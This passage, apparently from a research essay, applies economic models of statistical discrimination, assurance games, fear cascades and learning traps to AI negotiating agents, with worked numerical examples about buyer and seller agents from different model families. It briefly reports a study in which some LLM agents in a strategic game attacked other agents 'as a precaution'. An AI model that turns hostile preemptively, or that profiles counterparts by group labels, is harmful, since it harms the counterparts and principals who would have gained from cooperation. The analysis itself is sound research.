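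The disadvantaged group in this case cannot escape by agreeing on better expectations. Its members are already making their best choice given what the favoured group does, and equal treatment would require the favoured group to invest less. Specialisation can even benefit both groups. If investing is so expensive that under equal treatment nobody would invest and firms would produce nothing, everybody is better off in an unequal equilibrium where one group invests.

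Whether this applies to bargaining depends on what the buyer needs. A retailer's agent might want a few suppliers for custom work, which requires open negotiation, and many for standard goods, which it can buy at arm's length. If family Y already provides enough partners for custom work, good faith from family X is worth less to the retailer, and sellers in family Y benefit from keeping its value low.

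### Choosing what to find out

In the espresso example, everybody gets the same background check, but a real negotiator can decide which counterparts to investigate and what to look for. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022) models an employer who promotes one of two workers, Michael or Wendy. The employer can learn anything about their productivity, but learning more takes more attention. Each worker chooses between high and low effort. In the paper's numerical example, a worker is productive 80% of the time with high effort and 60% of the time with low effort.

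Suppose the employer expects Michael to work hard and Wendy not to. Michael is the safe choice, so the employer saves attention by looking mainly for signs that Wendy has done better. With the cost of attention in the example, the best plan gives Michael a 98% chance of promotion if he is more productive, 74% if they are equally productive, and 9% if Wendy is more productive. The employer's expected revenue is 0.90, compared with 0.92 if information were free. Under this plan, high effort raises Michael's chance of promotion by nearly ten percentage points and Wendy's by less. If the cost of effort lies between the two gains, he works hard and she doesn't, as the employer expected. The paper's subtitle, "Arrow Meets Phelps", refers to this combination. The employer has better reason to trust Michael, and better information about when to reward him, only because of its own choices.

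Whether this can happen depends on how hard it is for the employer to take in information. If it is very easy, the only equilibrium is one in which the employer is impartial and both workers make a high effort. If it is very hard, the employer is impartial and both workers make a low effort. Discrimination is possible only in between, so making information easier to take in can introduce discrimination.

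In Coate and Loury's model the discriminatory equilibrium is bad for everybody, but here Michael prefers it to either impartial one. For part of the middle range it is also the most profitable equilibrium for the employer, who then has no reason to try to leave it, because under the impartial alternative both workers would slack and the employer would have to compare them carefully.

These results depend on the workers competing for a single promotion. Echenique and Li explain that if the employer contracted with each worker separately, discriminating between identical workers would generally not maximize profit. Their model therefore fits a buying agent that picks one of several rival sellers better than one that decides how to treat each individual seller. The equal-rate rule also works differently here, because requiring equal chances of promotion removes the discriminatory equilibrium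 without creating a patronizing one.

### Unequal deals without bad faith

In all the models so far, the disadvantaged group ends up with lower skill, effort or good faith. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (Kamp and Fish, 2025) shows that expectations can produce unequal deals even when nobody's quality changes. Firms and job candidates meet at random and bargain over a surplus of 1. A coin toss decides who makes the first offer. After a rejection, either side can leave, at a cost, to find another match. If both stay, the surplus shrinks and the side that rejected the offer makes the next one.

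Every firm and candidate has the same skills, the same right to the surplus and the same chance of proposing first. Even so, in some equilibria firms give one kind of candidate far more than another. A candidate who expects the same poor offer from every other firm gains little by leaving, and so accepts. The firm's threat to hold out is credible for the same reason.

The gap between the two kinds of candidate can be large. Suppose both kinds are equally common, the surplus shrinks by 10% after each rejected round, and Kamp and Fish's parameter for leaving the match is 0.1. Their formulas then allow an equilibrium in which firms keep 94% of the surplus with one kind of candidate and 10% with the other. Both kinds accept these offers immediately, so no surplus is lost. By the definition used here, the disadvantaged candidates face hard offers, but nobody starts to behave badly in return.

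Kamp and Fish also ask whether learning algorithms could reach such outcomes. They study one that repeatedly chooses the strategy that would have done best so far, with a penalty for moving away from a reference point. In a two-round game where offers are multiples of 1/16, a firm that starts by offering half can end up giving the candidate either 1/16 or 15/16, depending only on the candidate's initial strategy. Every pair of starting strategies they simulated settled into an equilibrium, usually an unequal one. LLM agents don't learn by this algorithm, but their developers also choose starting points for them through default instructions and opening offers.

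### Where AI bargaining may differ

Coate and Loury assume that many separate people decide whether to invest. A worker who invests bears the full cost, but everyone in the group benefits from the improvement in its reputation. If good faith depends mostly on the instructions that principals write for their agents, AI bargaining has the same structure. If it depends mostly on training, a single developer decides for the whole family and gets much of the benefit of a better reputation. That developer could move family X from 20% to 70% without waiting for anyone else, as long as buyers noticed the change.

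Concentration among buyers could also help. When buyers' agents run on a few models, changing one model's default posture might reach the 46% of the market needed in the example.

Counterparts also need some idea of how buyers will treat them. A seller's agent may not know which labels the buyer can see, let alone what the buyer infers from them. Suppose sellers in both families expect half the buyers to be open after a clean check. Preparing is then worth 2 to everyone, and if the middle costs are spread evenly, 45% of each family prepares. Once buyers learn this, they have no reason to treat the families differently. The loop in Coate and Loury's model breaks because sellers can't respond in advance to a suspicion they don't know about.

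But sellers can anticipate the buyer's rule without seeing it. The workers in Echenique and Li's model never observe how the employer evaluates them, but they expect it correctly. A person selling one coffee machine has little chance of forming such an expectation, while a developer with records of thousands of failed negotiations could form one by comparing its own family's results with those of other families.

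An AI seller could also react to a hard offer during the conversation. Coate and Loury's model covers preparation but not retaliation, because its workers make their choice before they meet an employer. A seller's agent could withhold the service history because it has just received an offer of £650, without any beliefs about how buyers see family X. Experiments would need to test whether agents behave like this.

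The models also assume that buyers hold correct beliefs and act on them consistently. An LLM agent might overreact to the label or ignore a clean check, and then the predicted shares of 70% and 20% would be wrong. Testing the accuracy of the agent's beliefs wouldn't reveal that its expectations are self-fulfilling, because in equilibrium the beliefs are accurate for both families. Patty and Penn make a related point about research on algorithmic fairness, which usually treats the traits an algorithm measures as fixed. They argue for fairness measures that account for people changing those traits in response to the algorithm.

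In Coate and Loury's model, only the employer is unsure about the other party. Workers know what they will earn if they get the better task. In a negotiation, a seller's agent may be as unsure about the buyer as the buyer is about the seller, so it may be guarded because it is suspicious rather than because it has decided that good faith isn't worthwhile.

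## Theory: mutual suspicion between parties that would prefer to cooperate

When each side of a negotiation is unsure about the other, both may be hostile only because they expect hostility, and they can end up in a conflict neither wanted.

### The assurance game

Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent choose at the same time whether to be open or hostile. The table gives an agent's own payoffs and applies to both sides.

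| | Other side is open | Other side is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is open | 4 | 0 |
| Agent is hostile | 3 | 2 |

Each agent does best by matching the other. An agent facing an open counterpart earns 4 if it is open too and 3 if it is hostile. If the counterpart is hostile, the agent earns 2 by being hostile and nothing by being open. Mutual openness and mutual hostility are therefore both equilibria, although both agents prefer mutual openness. Economists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

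If *q* is the chance that the other side is open, openness earns 4*q* on average and hostility earns 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which is 2 + *q*. Openness pays only if

4*q* ≥ 2 + *q*, so *q* ≥ 2/3

An agent that sees a 60% chance that its counterpart will be open will be hostile, although it would rather cooperate. If its counterpart reasons the same way, each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 4.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) gives a general formula for this cutoff, with payoffs rescaled so that mutual openness is worth 1 and mutual hostility 0. If *l* is what an open agent loses when it meets hostility, and *g* is what a hostile agent gets when it meets openness, the cutoff is *l* ÷ (1 + *l* − *g*). Here *l* is 1 and *g* is 1/2, which gives 2/3 again. Increasing either *l* or *g* raises the confidence an agent needs before it will be open.

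If both agents knew these were the payoffs, and each knew that the other knew, they would have good reason to choose openness. The difficulty starts when an agent can't rule out that its counterpart is one of the few that prefer hostility.

### Fear of a hostile few

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show how far this doubt can spread. Two countries each decide whether to buy new weapons. Peace is worth 0 to both. A country that arms pays a cost *c* and gains *µ* if the other side is unarmed. A country that stays unarmed while the other arms loses *d*. (The payoffs in the table above fit this game if *c* is 2, *µ* is 1, *d* is 4, and every payoff is 4 higher.)

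The cost *c* varies, and each country knows only its own. A country whose cost is below *µ* arms whatever the other does. The rest prefer mutual peace, but they will arm if they are worried enough. If *p* is the chance that the other side arms, a country arms when

*c* ≤ *µ* + *p* × (*d* − *µ*)

Suppose *d* is 4, *µ* is 0.1, and costs range evenly from 0 to 3. Only 3.3% of countries would arm whatever the other country did. But the 3.3% risk of meeting one of them makes countries with slightly higher costs arm too, which raises the share to 7.7%. The higher risk makes more countries arm, and the share rises to 13%, then 21%, and reaches 100% after eight rounds. Each country can work through these rounds of reasoning before anyone acts, so in the only equilibrium every country arms.

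Baliga and Sjöström's general condition, which they call the multiplier condition, is that *F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the share of countries with a cost of *c* or less. When it holds, every country arms, however small *µ* is. It fails if countries with low costs are rare enough, because fear of them alone is then not enough to make countries with higher costs arm.

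The spiral also stops if some parties never turn hostile. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) includes countries whose cost of arming exceeds *d*, which stay peaceful even when they expect an attack. If costs in the example range evenly from 0 to 5, 20% of countries never arm and 2% always do. The share that arms then settles at 9%. An AI developer could create such a group by training its agents to stay open whatever they expect other agents to do, although those agents could exploit them.

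The contagion also requires each side to fear the other. Baliga and Sjöström point out that it cannot occur if one side's preferences are common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows them, knows that everybody else knows them, and so on.

### A label that starts a cascade

Basu applied this reasoning to groups. *Racial Conflict and the Malignancy of Identity* (Basu, 2005) considers people who use race to judge how a stranger is likely to behave. In some settings this makes conflict inevitable, even though many of those involved have no aggressive preference. There would be no conflict if people had common knowledge of each other's preferences. In *On the Salience of Ethnic Conflict*, Esteban and Ray describe Basu's argument as one of "belief contagion".

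An invented example shows how a label can have this effect. A platform sorts its negotiations into two equally common classes, A and B, and shows both agents the class. In class A, 10% of agents are truly hostile, and the rest turn hostile only if they expect enough hostility.

| Share of agents in class A | Turn hostile if they expect hostility of at least | Total hostile after they turn |
|---|---|---|
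| 10% | (always hostile) | 10% |
| 15% | 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 25% | 45% |
| 25% | 45% | 70% |
| 30% | 70% | 100% |

The thresholds differ because hostility has a higher cost for some agents than for others. With *µ* at 1 and *d* at 4, the thresholds correspond to costs from 1.3 for the most nervous agents to 3.1 for the calmest. Each group that turns hostile raises the total just enough to reach the next group's threshold, so everyone in class A ends up hostile, although 90% of them would prefer mutual openness.

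No agent in class B is truly hostile. Suppose 25% of the class would turn hostile if they expected at least 10% hostility, and the rest have the same thresholds as agents in class A. When the agents see the label B, they can all be open.

Now suppose the platform hides the class, and the agents have no other way to work it out. Each agent then expects 5% of counterparts to be truly hostile, the average of 10% and zero. This is below everyone's threshold, so the cascade never starts. The share of agents who act with hostility falls from half to 5%. The calmest agents in class A used to earn 0.9 each from mutual hostility, and now earn 3.6 on average. Agents in class B still meet only each other and still earn 4, so nobody is worse off.

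The label was accurate, since class A did contain more hostile agents. But a true difference of ten percentage points, which Phelps's employer would have treated as a small adjustment, became a difference of a hundred points in conduct. The result is also fragile, because the cascade would not start, even with the label, if 9% of class A were truly hostile instead of 10%. *Homicide in black and white* (O'Flaherty and Sethi, 2010) finds the same sensitivity in a model where people expect violence from particular pairings of groups, and small underlying differences can produce large differences in murder rates.

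Hiding the label can also make things worse. Suppose 30% of class A were truly hostile, with the extra 20 points coming from the agents who were quickest to turn hostile. The average across the two classes would be 15%, and the cascade would also run through class B, which had been peaceful while the label was visible. Even with an average of 5%, openness is possible but not guaranteed. If a rumour led agents to expect hostility of 10% or more, they would all turn hostile, which would make the rumour true.

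The example assumes that both agents see the same label. Laruelle and Rocha (2022), in *Discrimination in Heterogeneous Games*, study players who see the other side's type but not their own. In coordination games, such as the assurance game, they find no symmetric equilibrium in which players treat types differently. A player who doesn't know its own label expects roughly the same treatment from everyone, so it has no reason to be hostile to only one label, unless that label also predicts who is truly hostile. AI negotiators that don't know which labels the other side sees would be in the same position.

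### When talk helps

Promising openness beforehand may not reassure the other agent. Economists call such promises cheap talk because they bind nobody and don't directly change payoffs. In the assurance game, even a hostile agent wants its counterpart to be open, because that raises its own payoff from 2 to 3. Every agent therefore has a motive to promise openness, and if they all do, the promise carries no information.

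Baliga and Sjöström found a way round this problem. In their solution, countries call themselves either "doves" or "hawks" before deciding whether to arm. Those with middling costs, the "fairly tough", say "hawk". Both the peaceful majority and the "very tough", a group that includes every country that always arms, say "dove". What happens next depends on the two messages:

- If both say "hawk", neither arms, since each has shown that it isn't one of those that always arm.
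- If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm.
- If both say "dove", the peaceful ones stay unarmed and the very tough ones arm.

Fairly tough countries say "hawk" because they care most about not guessing wrong, and sending the message lets them know what will follow. Once they have identified themselves, fear can no longer spread from one group to the next among the remaining countries. The same would happen in class A if the 15% of agents with the lowest threshold identified themselves. Truly hostile agents would then make up about 12% of the rest, well below the 25% at which the next group turns hostile.

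If countries that always arm are rare enough, this kind of talk can reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. But very tough countries that call themselves doves will sometimes arm against peaceful ones. Baliga and Sjöström's historical example is Hitler, who signed a naval accord with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to respect. There are also equilibria in which both sides ignore the messages, and another in which talk secures peace only about half the time.

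LLM agents have shown a similar pattern. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends at the first attack. Some agents justified attacking as a precaution. Without communication, one-sided and simultaneous attacks were about equally common. A public message channel reduced simultaneous attacks, leaving mostly one-sided ones. This is consistent with messages reassuring fearful agents but not restraining those determined to attack.

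Reassurance may be more convincing if it costs something. In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, a costly private message reduces the chance of conflict between two parties that would prefer peace. The cost has to be moderate, because bad types will copy a message that costs too little and nobody will send one that costs too much. For example, a seller's agent could pay for an independent inspection, but the fee would have to be worth paying on an £800 machine.

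A third party's statements can make two sides more hostile to each other. Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist who benefits when one side's leader is aggressive and who knows that leader's true preferences. The extremist makes a provocative statement only when the leader is wavering and the statement will push them into hostility. The other side knows the extremist's motive but still has to react, because it expects the provoked leader to become hostile. Silence doesn't reassure the other side either, because it is a sign that the leader may be too hostile to need provoking.

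### Pessimism on either side

In the cascade, agents' preferences are fixed and only their conduct changes. *Complementary Bias* (Craig and Fryer, 2017) combines mutual suspicion with the idea, also found in Coate and Loury, that people decide whether to become good partners, and it lets both sides make that decision. Workers choose whether to acquire skills, and firms choose whether to create a workplace that suits a particular group, for example by offering flexible hours. After each side gets a noisy signal of the other's choice, workers decide whether to apply and firms decide whom to hire.

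Pessimism on either side can keep a group in a bad equilibrium. If workers expect a hostile workplace, they don't train, and firms are then right not to adapt. There is always an equilibrium in which nobody invests, and under Craig and Fryer's assumptions it survives small shocks.

In their numerical example, the two sides are symmetric. If a side expects a share *x* of the other side to invest, and *x* is at least 1/4, the share of its own members who invest is

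1.75*x* − 0.25, up to a maximum of 1

Below 1/4 it is 0.75*x*. The expected and actual shares are equal at zero, one-third and one. If both sides expect 30%, only 27.5% of each will invest, and the shares keep falling towards zero. If both expect 40%, 45% will invest, and the shares rise until everyone invests. Any small joint change in expectations therefore moves the two sides away from the equilibrium at one-third.

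Correcting one side's beliefs may not be enough. Craig and Fryer imagine that after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, employers immediately stopped discriminating and held the same beliefs about Black and white workers. If Black workers still expected hostility, they would not invest, and employers would lower their opinion again. Similarly, a platform might persuade buyers that family X's sellers bargain in good faith. But if those sellers still expect buyers to exploit frankness, they will stay guarded, and the buyers will soon stop believing the platform.

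A rule that firms must make job offers to both groups at the same rate can fail because, if nobody from the disadvantaged group applies, firms can comply without hiring any of them. Small groups are also at a disadvantage when adapting to a group has a fixed cost, since a firm earns less from adapting to fewer workers. Developers of buying agents might likewise put less effort into making them work well with a rare model family.

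Craig and Fryer consider four decisions that a policy could control to move the market to a better equilibrium: the workers' investment, the firms' investment, the workers' standard for applying and the firms' standard for hiring. They prove that controlling only one of these is not enough to guarantee the move from any bad starting point, and that the fastest approach is to change both sides' investments together. In a revised version of the paper (2018), they argue that a policy must address both sides' expectations at once. They favour a form of insurance, in which the government observes noisy signals of who has invested and rewards workers and firms accordingly.

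Craig and Fryer's evidence from job training is weaker than their theory. Two programmes that involved employers closely, Year Up and Per Scholas, raised participants' earnings by about 30%, compared with an average of 9.3% across 207 other programmes. Craig and Fryer call this evidence preliminary, and the two programmes differed from the others in many ways besides employer involvement.

This result is in some tension with Baliga and Sjöström's finding that making one side's preferences public can stop the spiral. The results differ because the other side has different worries in each case. A country that fears an attack can relax once it knows its neighbour is peaceful, but a worker who learns that firms are willing to hire still has to train, and a firm still has to adapt its workplace. If a seller's agent can become open by changing its next message, a trustworthy disclosure by the buyer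 could be enough. If openness requires an inspection and new instructions from the principal, both sides probably need a reason to prepare.

### What favours openness or hostility

When both outcomes are possible, the payoffs can help predict which is more likely. An equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice for an agent that thinks the other side is equally likely to be open or hostile. In the assurance game above, such an agent expects 2 from being open and 2.5 from being hostile, so mutual hostility is risk-dominant even though mutual openness has twice the payoff. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) cites earlier theory in which small, persistent shocks lead a population to the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run, but warns that LLM agents may not form beliefs the way such theories assume.

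As expected, caution reduces cooperation among simpler learning agents. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) trained agents on a stag hunt in which hunting the stag together gave each agent a reward of 4, hunting the hare always gave 2, and hunting the stag alone gave nothing. The more risk-averse agents settled on the hare, with team returns near 20, while the less risk-averse ones reached about 60. But the stag hunters' returns fell sharply when their partners behaved erratically, so the cautious agents got some protection in exchange for their lower returns.

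Limiting the loss from misplaced trust can reverse the prediction. If an open agent that meets hostility gets 1.5 instead of 0, openness is the better choice when the other party is more than one-third likely to be open, down from two-thirds. A buying agent might limit its loss by revealing its timetable first, and its budget only after the seller has shared the service history.

History can also determine the outcome by drawing everyone's attention to a label. In *Discrimination as Focal Point*, Basu (2017) describes two employers who each choose one of four equally able workers, two white and two Black. An employer earns 2 if the other employer picks the same worker and 1 otherwise. If both ignore race, each earns 1.25 on average. If both favour the same race, each averages 1.5, and if they favour different races, each gets 1. Race is unrelated to ability here, but an employer who expects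 the other to favour white workers does best to favour them too.

None of this applies if an agent would rather exploit an open counterpart than cooperate with it. If hostility against openness yielded 5 instead of 3, hostility would be the agent's best choice whatever it expected the counterpart to do, so reassurance would be pointless.

A more serious doubt for bargaining is that hostility often isn't the best answer to hostility in a dispute over price alone, contrary to the other column of the table. The espresso seller whose lowest price is £600 gains £50 by accepting a final offer of £650 and nothing by walking away. Baliga and Sjöström note that when toughness makes the other side back down, uncertainty can promote peace by keeping greed in check, because each side fears a clash with an opponent that won't yield. The assurance game better fits the choice of whether to disclose information,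 since a frank agent can lose a lot to a guarded one. An AI negotiator's suspicion is therefore more likely to spread through withheld information than through hard bargaining over price, unless its counterparts punish low offers even at a cost to themselves.

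## Theory: records shaped by earlier hostility

If family X's sellers bargain in better faith than buyers expect, buyers should eventually learn this from dealing with them, but being guarded can prevent it. A guarded agent never finds out how the counterpart would have answered an open offer, and it may record a hostile reply to its own hostile offer as a sign of bad character.

### An agent that stops learning

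Suppose a buying agent deals with sellers from family X one after another, and 70% of them bargain in good faith. The agent starts as if it had already seen six good encounters and three bad ones, so it estimates the good-faith rate at 6 ÷ 9, or 67%. Each open encounter adds one good or one bad result to the count. As in the espresso machine example, the agent is open only if its estimate is at least 60%. When it is guarded, it learns nothing, because about half of the talks fail whether or not the seller bargains in good faith.

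One bad encounter lowers the estimate to 6 ÷ 10, or 60%, which is just enough for the agent to stay open. A second lowers it to 6 ÷ 11, or 55%, and the agent is guarded from then on. The chance that the first two encounters are both bad is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The estimate has a 22% chance of falling below 60% within three encounters, and about a 43% chance of ever doing so.

An agent that thinks too well of family X eventually corrects its error, because it keeps dealing openly with X and so keeps collecting evidence that lowers its estimate. Onuchic uses the term "learning traps" for outcomes in which employers learn too little about a disfavoured group to correct their opinion of it.

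A shared record can spread one agent's bad luck to many others. If a hundred buying agents use the same record and deal with family X in turn, two bad encounters at the start make all hundred guarded, including the 98 that have never met a seller from the family. With separate records, about 43 of them would eventually fall into the trap and the rest would stay open. Sharing works much better if the agents collect evidence before anyone acts on it. If all hundred deal openly once and then pool their results, the joint estimate has only about a 1% chance of being below 60%.

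A patient agent would test family X a little longer, because what it learns could help it in later deals. But when thousands of agents share a record, the agent that runs a test takes the whole loss from it, while the others get most of the benefit.

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models this problem in a hiring market. Firms take turns hiring, and each picks one worker from a new set of candidates. They use a shared record of past hires to predict skill from visible characteristics, such as exam scores. The link between characteristics and skill is the same in both groups, but firms don't know this and estimate it separately for each. If the first few hires from one group do badly, firms may never hire from that group again, which Komiyama and Noda call perpetual underestimation.

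The mix of candidates determines how likely this is. When every firm sees one candidate from each group, the error corrects itself, because the favoured group's candidate is sometimes weak and the firm then hires the other one, adding a new case to the record. But when one minority candidate competes with many majority candidates, at least one majority candidate nearly always looks better. Komiyama and Noda prove that perpetual underestimation remains a substantial risk once the number of majority candidates per firm exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of firms. With a million firms, 20 majority candidates to each minority candidate are enough. They also show that a temporary subsidy for hiring from the neglected group can prevent this underestimation.

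Differences between individual sellers could also lead the buying agent to start learning again. If it can run the background check from the earlier example, a clean result raises its estimate for that seller from 55% to 71%, which is high enough for it to be open with the seller. But if its estimate for the family has fallen below 43%, it stays guarded even after a clean check.

### Records of failure and records of success

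Many records capture some kinds of events better than others. *Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2026) compares jobs where employers mainly notice successes, such as high-stakes sales, with jobs where they mainly notice failures, such as flying airliners. In the simplest version of the model, an employer has one task and two workers, A and B. A is slightly more likely to be good, and the employer learns about a worker only by giving them the task.

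If the employer notices only successes, a period without news counts against A. The employer's opinion of A falls until it equals the employer's opinion of B, and the two then share the task equally until one of them has a success. Suppose A is 70% likely to be good and B 69%, and a good worker has one success a year on average. A's head start then lasts only 17 days.

If the employer notices only failures, a period without news counts in A's favour. The employer's opinion of A keeps rising, and B gets a turn only if A turns out to be bad. Let *p* be the chance that A is good, *f* the rate at which a bad worker fails, and *r* the rate at which workers discount future pay. When the two workers are almost equally promising, B's expected lifetime pay as a share of A's is close to

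(1 − *p*) × *f* ÷ (*f* + *r*)

If a bad worker fails once a year on average and the discount rate is 10%, B can expect 27% of what A can. Even if bad workers failed immediately, the share would rise only to 30%, because a good A never gives up the task.

Most jobs produce news of both successes and failures. Bardhi and colleagues prove that if successes arrive faster than failures, the pay gap disappears as the workers become more alike. But for a fixed difference between the workers, the gap doesn't narrow if successes are recorded only slightly faster than failures. They also show that flexible wages don't solve the problem and that scarcer jobs make it worse.

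Giving both workers a pass-fail interview before the first hire doesn't help much either. B goes first only if B passes and A fails, which happens at most a quarter of the time for nearly identical workers, even if the interview is almost perfectly accurate. A finely graded score can raise B's chance of going first to nearly one-half.

A platform for AI negotiators may log complaints and broken-off talks more carefully than smooth deals, which would make its record mainly one of failures. A buying agent that needs a single supplier would then stay with a seller from family Y that had never let it down, and might never try a seller from family X. This effect depends on sellers competing for the same business, because a buyer that can deal with every seller separately has no reason to pass over family X.

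### When ratings mean different things

*Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (Che, Kim and Zhong, 2019) shows that imperfect ratings can give buyers a reason to use group labels, even though ratings describe individuals and so should make labels less important. Sellers in the model are high or low quality, and their quality changes from time to time. Each seller belongs to one of two identical groups and has a good or bad rating, which a platform may correct after a trade. Buyers see both the group and the rating.

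The chance that a seller with a good rating really is high quality is

1 − *d* ÷ (2*d* + *n* × *a*)

Here *d* is the rate at which sellers change quality, *n* is how often a seller with a good rating trades, and *a* is the chance that a trade corrects a wrong rating. Suppose *d* is 0.1 per month and *a* is 0.5. If well-rated sellers trade twice a month in family Y and once every five months in family X, a well-rated seller has a 92% chance of being high quality in family Y and a 67% chance in family X. So buyers have good reason to prefer family Y's well-rated sellers, and their preference keeps those ratings more reliable. This happens even though the rating algorithm treats both families alike and no buyer holds a false belief.

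The same loop doesn't arise among sellers with bad ratings. If buyers trade more with family Y's badly rated sellers, those ratings become more reliable too, which drives buyers away again.

This kind of discrimination arises only if buyers don't crowd each other out too much when they pursue the same sellers. The number of buyers and the quality of the ratings must also lie in a middle range. Buyers learn little about any seller from very low-quality ratings, and when ratings are very good, they have no need to consider the seller's group. Che and colleagues conclude that improving the ratings may create discrimination at first and remove it only later.

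Unlike in Coate and Loury's model, discrimination can exist here even when there is only one equilibrium with equal treatment, because the groups draw on the same pool of buyers. Equal treatment may also be unstable, because if a few buyers shift to family Y, its ratings become more reliable, which attracts more buyers. Whenever discriminatory equilibria exist, at least one of them is stable.

Gu and Norman (2020), in *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination*, reach a similar conclusion in a model without ratings. Qualified workers who expect few good offers settle for lesser jobs. Those in their group still looking for work are then less qualified on average, so better employers demand stronger evidence from them. Both groups have the same skills throughout, but employers meet different samples of them.

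### Hostile replies mistaken for character

The models above treat each recorded result as genuine evidence about a seller or worker, but a hostile reply to a hostile offer may be much weaker evidence. Suppose bad-faith sellers always stall, while good-faith sellers never stall when a buyer is open, but half of them stall when they get a hard offer. If 70% of sellers are in good faith, a guarded buyer will see 65% of sellers stall (all of the 30% in bad faith and half of the other 70%). If it counts every stall as bad faith, its estimate of the good-faith rate will move towards 35%. In the learning trap the estimate stayed at 55%, but here it moves further from the truth as the buyer gains experience, and the buyer becomes more confident in it.

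Recording the opening offer next to the reply would help, but the buyer would also have to know how often good-faith sellers stall when they get a hard offer. To find out, it would have to make some open offers and compare the replies.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014), in *Cycles of Conflict*, show how misunderstandings can start a spiral of hostility, and why the spiral can end by itself. In their model, members of two groups take turns choosing to be open or hostile, with incentives like those in the assurance game. Each member sees only a noisy signal of the other group's last action, so an open action sometimes looks hostile. There is also some chance that the other group consists entirely of hostile types. A single misreading can therefore start a long exchange of hostility in which neither side knows who started it.

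Let *m* be the initial belief that the other group is truly hostile, and *e* the chance of misreading an open action. A member who sees hostility after *t* rounds puts the chance that the other group is truly hostile at

*m* ÷ (*m* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − (1 − *e*)^*t*))

The last bracket is the chance that at least one misreading has occurred, and one is enough to start a spiral between two peaceful groups. This chance approaches one as the rounds go by, so hostility becomes almost worthless as evidence and the belief falls back towards *m*.

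Suppose the payoffs are those of the assurance game, *m* is 20% and *e* is 10%. A member should be open if it thinks the chance that the other group is truly hostile is at most 44%. Its estimate of that chance is 71% after one round of hostility, then 57%, 48% and 42% in the next three rounds. It therefore tries openness in the fourth round, and if the other group is peaceful, cooperation resumes until the next misreading. Conflicts can last longer when misreadings are rarer. If *e* is only 1%, the estimate takes 30 rounds to fall far enough, because a misreading is then a less likely explanation for the hostility.

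Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that cooperation still restarts when members don't know how many rounds have passed, or when they can see any fixed number of past signals. An earlier version of their paper, *Cycles of Distrust* (2012), extends the argument to trade and communication between groups.

Coarse profiling may prevent this recovery, which requires an initial belief favourable enough to justify openness. In the espresso machine example, the buyer initially believes that 60% of family X's sellers bargain in bad faith, so returning to that belief would leave it guarded. Recovery also requires the parties to recognise that hostility can be a reaction to earlier hostility, but a buyer that counts every stall as bad faith doesn't recognise this.

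A fuller memory could end the conflict sooner. If members could tell that their own side had made the first hostile move, they would know that the other group's reply was not evidence of its type, and they would resume cooperation immediately. An AI negotiator could check its logs to see which side was hostile first, if the logs included its own offers.

### Escaping a bad reputation

A group's past can hold it back even when buyers interpret the record correctly. Kim and Loury (2018), in *Collective Reputation and the Dynamics of Statistical Discrimination*, add time to Coate and Loury's model, which may give the impression that a group could leave a bad equilibrium as soon as everybody became optimistic. Workers leave the market at random, and the newcomers who replace them decide once whether to train. Employers can't tell newcomers from older workers, so they judge everybody by the group's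 current average. A newcomer who trains must wait for that average to rise before getting the full reward.

In the earlier example, 20% of family X's sellers prepared to bargain in good faith, and buyers would be open after a clean check if the share reached 43%. Now suppose sellers trade repeatedly before leaving, and all newcomers expect the family to recover. Preparing is worth 4 to a seller if buyers already trust its family, but less if the seller may leave before they do. If the middle 50% of sellers have preparation costs spread evenly between 0 and 4, and sellers don't discount the future, the share reaches 43% after a little more than the average time a seller stays in the market. Modest impatience would prevent this recovery.

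If those costs all lie between 3 and 4, most newcomers will find them too high for a distant reward. Even under the best expectations, the share of sellers acting in good faith could rise only to 26%. Optimistic expectations could lead the family to recover only if the share were already about 41%. Kim and Loury call the range below such a point a "reputation trap". Just above it, a group may recover or decline, depending on what its members expect.

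Levin (2009), in *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, similarly finds that a group with a poor reputation may not benefit when conditions improve, and that a group with a strong reputation can keep it when conditions worsen.

For an AI model family, the wait depends on how quickly new versions replace old ones. A developer can avoid it by retiring all its old agents at once. Giving the new version its own label could also work, as long as buyers did not carry their old opinion over to it.

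### Distrust among learning agents

The economic models rely on strong assumptions about how people revise their beliefs. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) derives a learning rule, compares it with a language model's behaviour, and simulates a population that uses it.

Each simulated agent holds opinions on a set of yes-or-no questions and keeps a separate trust score for every other agent. An agent treats another's stated opinion as a possibly unreliable report of the truth. It moves its own opinion towards that of a speaker it trusts and away from that of a speaker it distrusts. It also trusts the speaker more after agreement and less after disagreement. When a trusted speaker disagrees with the agent, the agent mainly revises its opinion or its trust, whichever it was less sure of.

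The researchers tested both parts of the rule on one language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. To test the part about opinions, they gave the model six records about which of two fictional places or things fitted a description, such as which canal lock had opened first, and a conclusion from an analyst with a known track record. They measured the analyst's influence by how much further evidence it took to change the model's answer. The model's opinion changed in the direction the rule predicted in 94.7% of 550 measurements.

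The trust tests compared the model's estimates of how likely another agent's judgement was to be sound, before and after that agent sent a new message. The direction of change matched the learning rule in 86.0% of 712 measurements. These tests contained no group labels, so they support the learning rule but are not evidence that the model is biased towards a group.

Caticha and colleagues added the bias only in the simulations. They randomly gave each of 100 mathematical agents the label A or B, which had nothing to do with the questions. Some agents then perceived more agreement than there really was with speakers who shared their label, and less with the others. In a further set of simulations, the bias ran the other way. The populations settled into four states:

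| Bias in the population | Trust | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Little bias, or few biased agents | Two hostile camps, unrelated to the labels | Follow the camps |
| Common bias towards the agent's own label | Follows the labels | Follow the labels |
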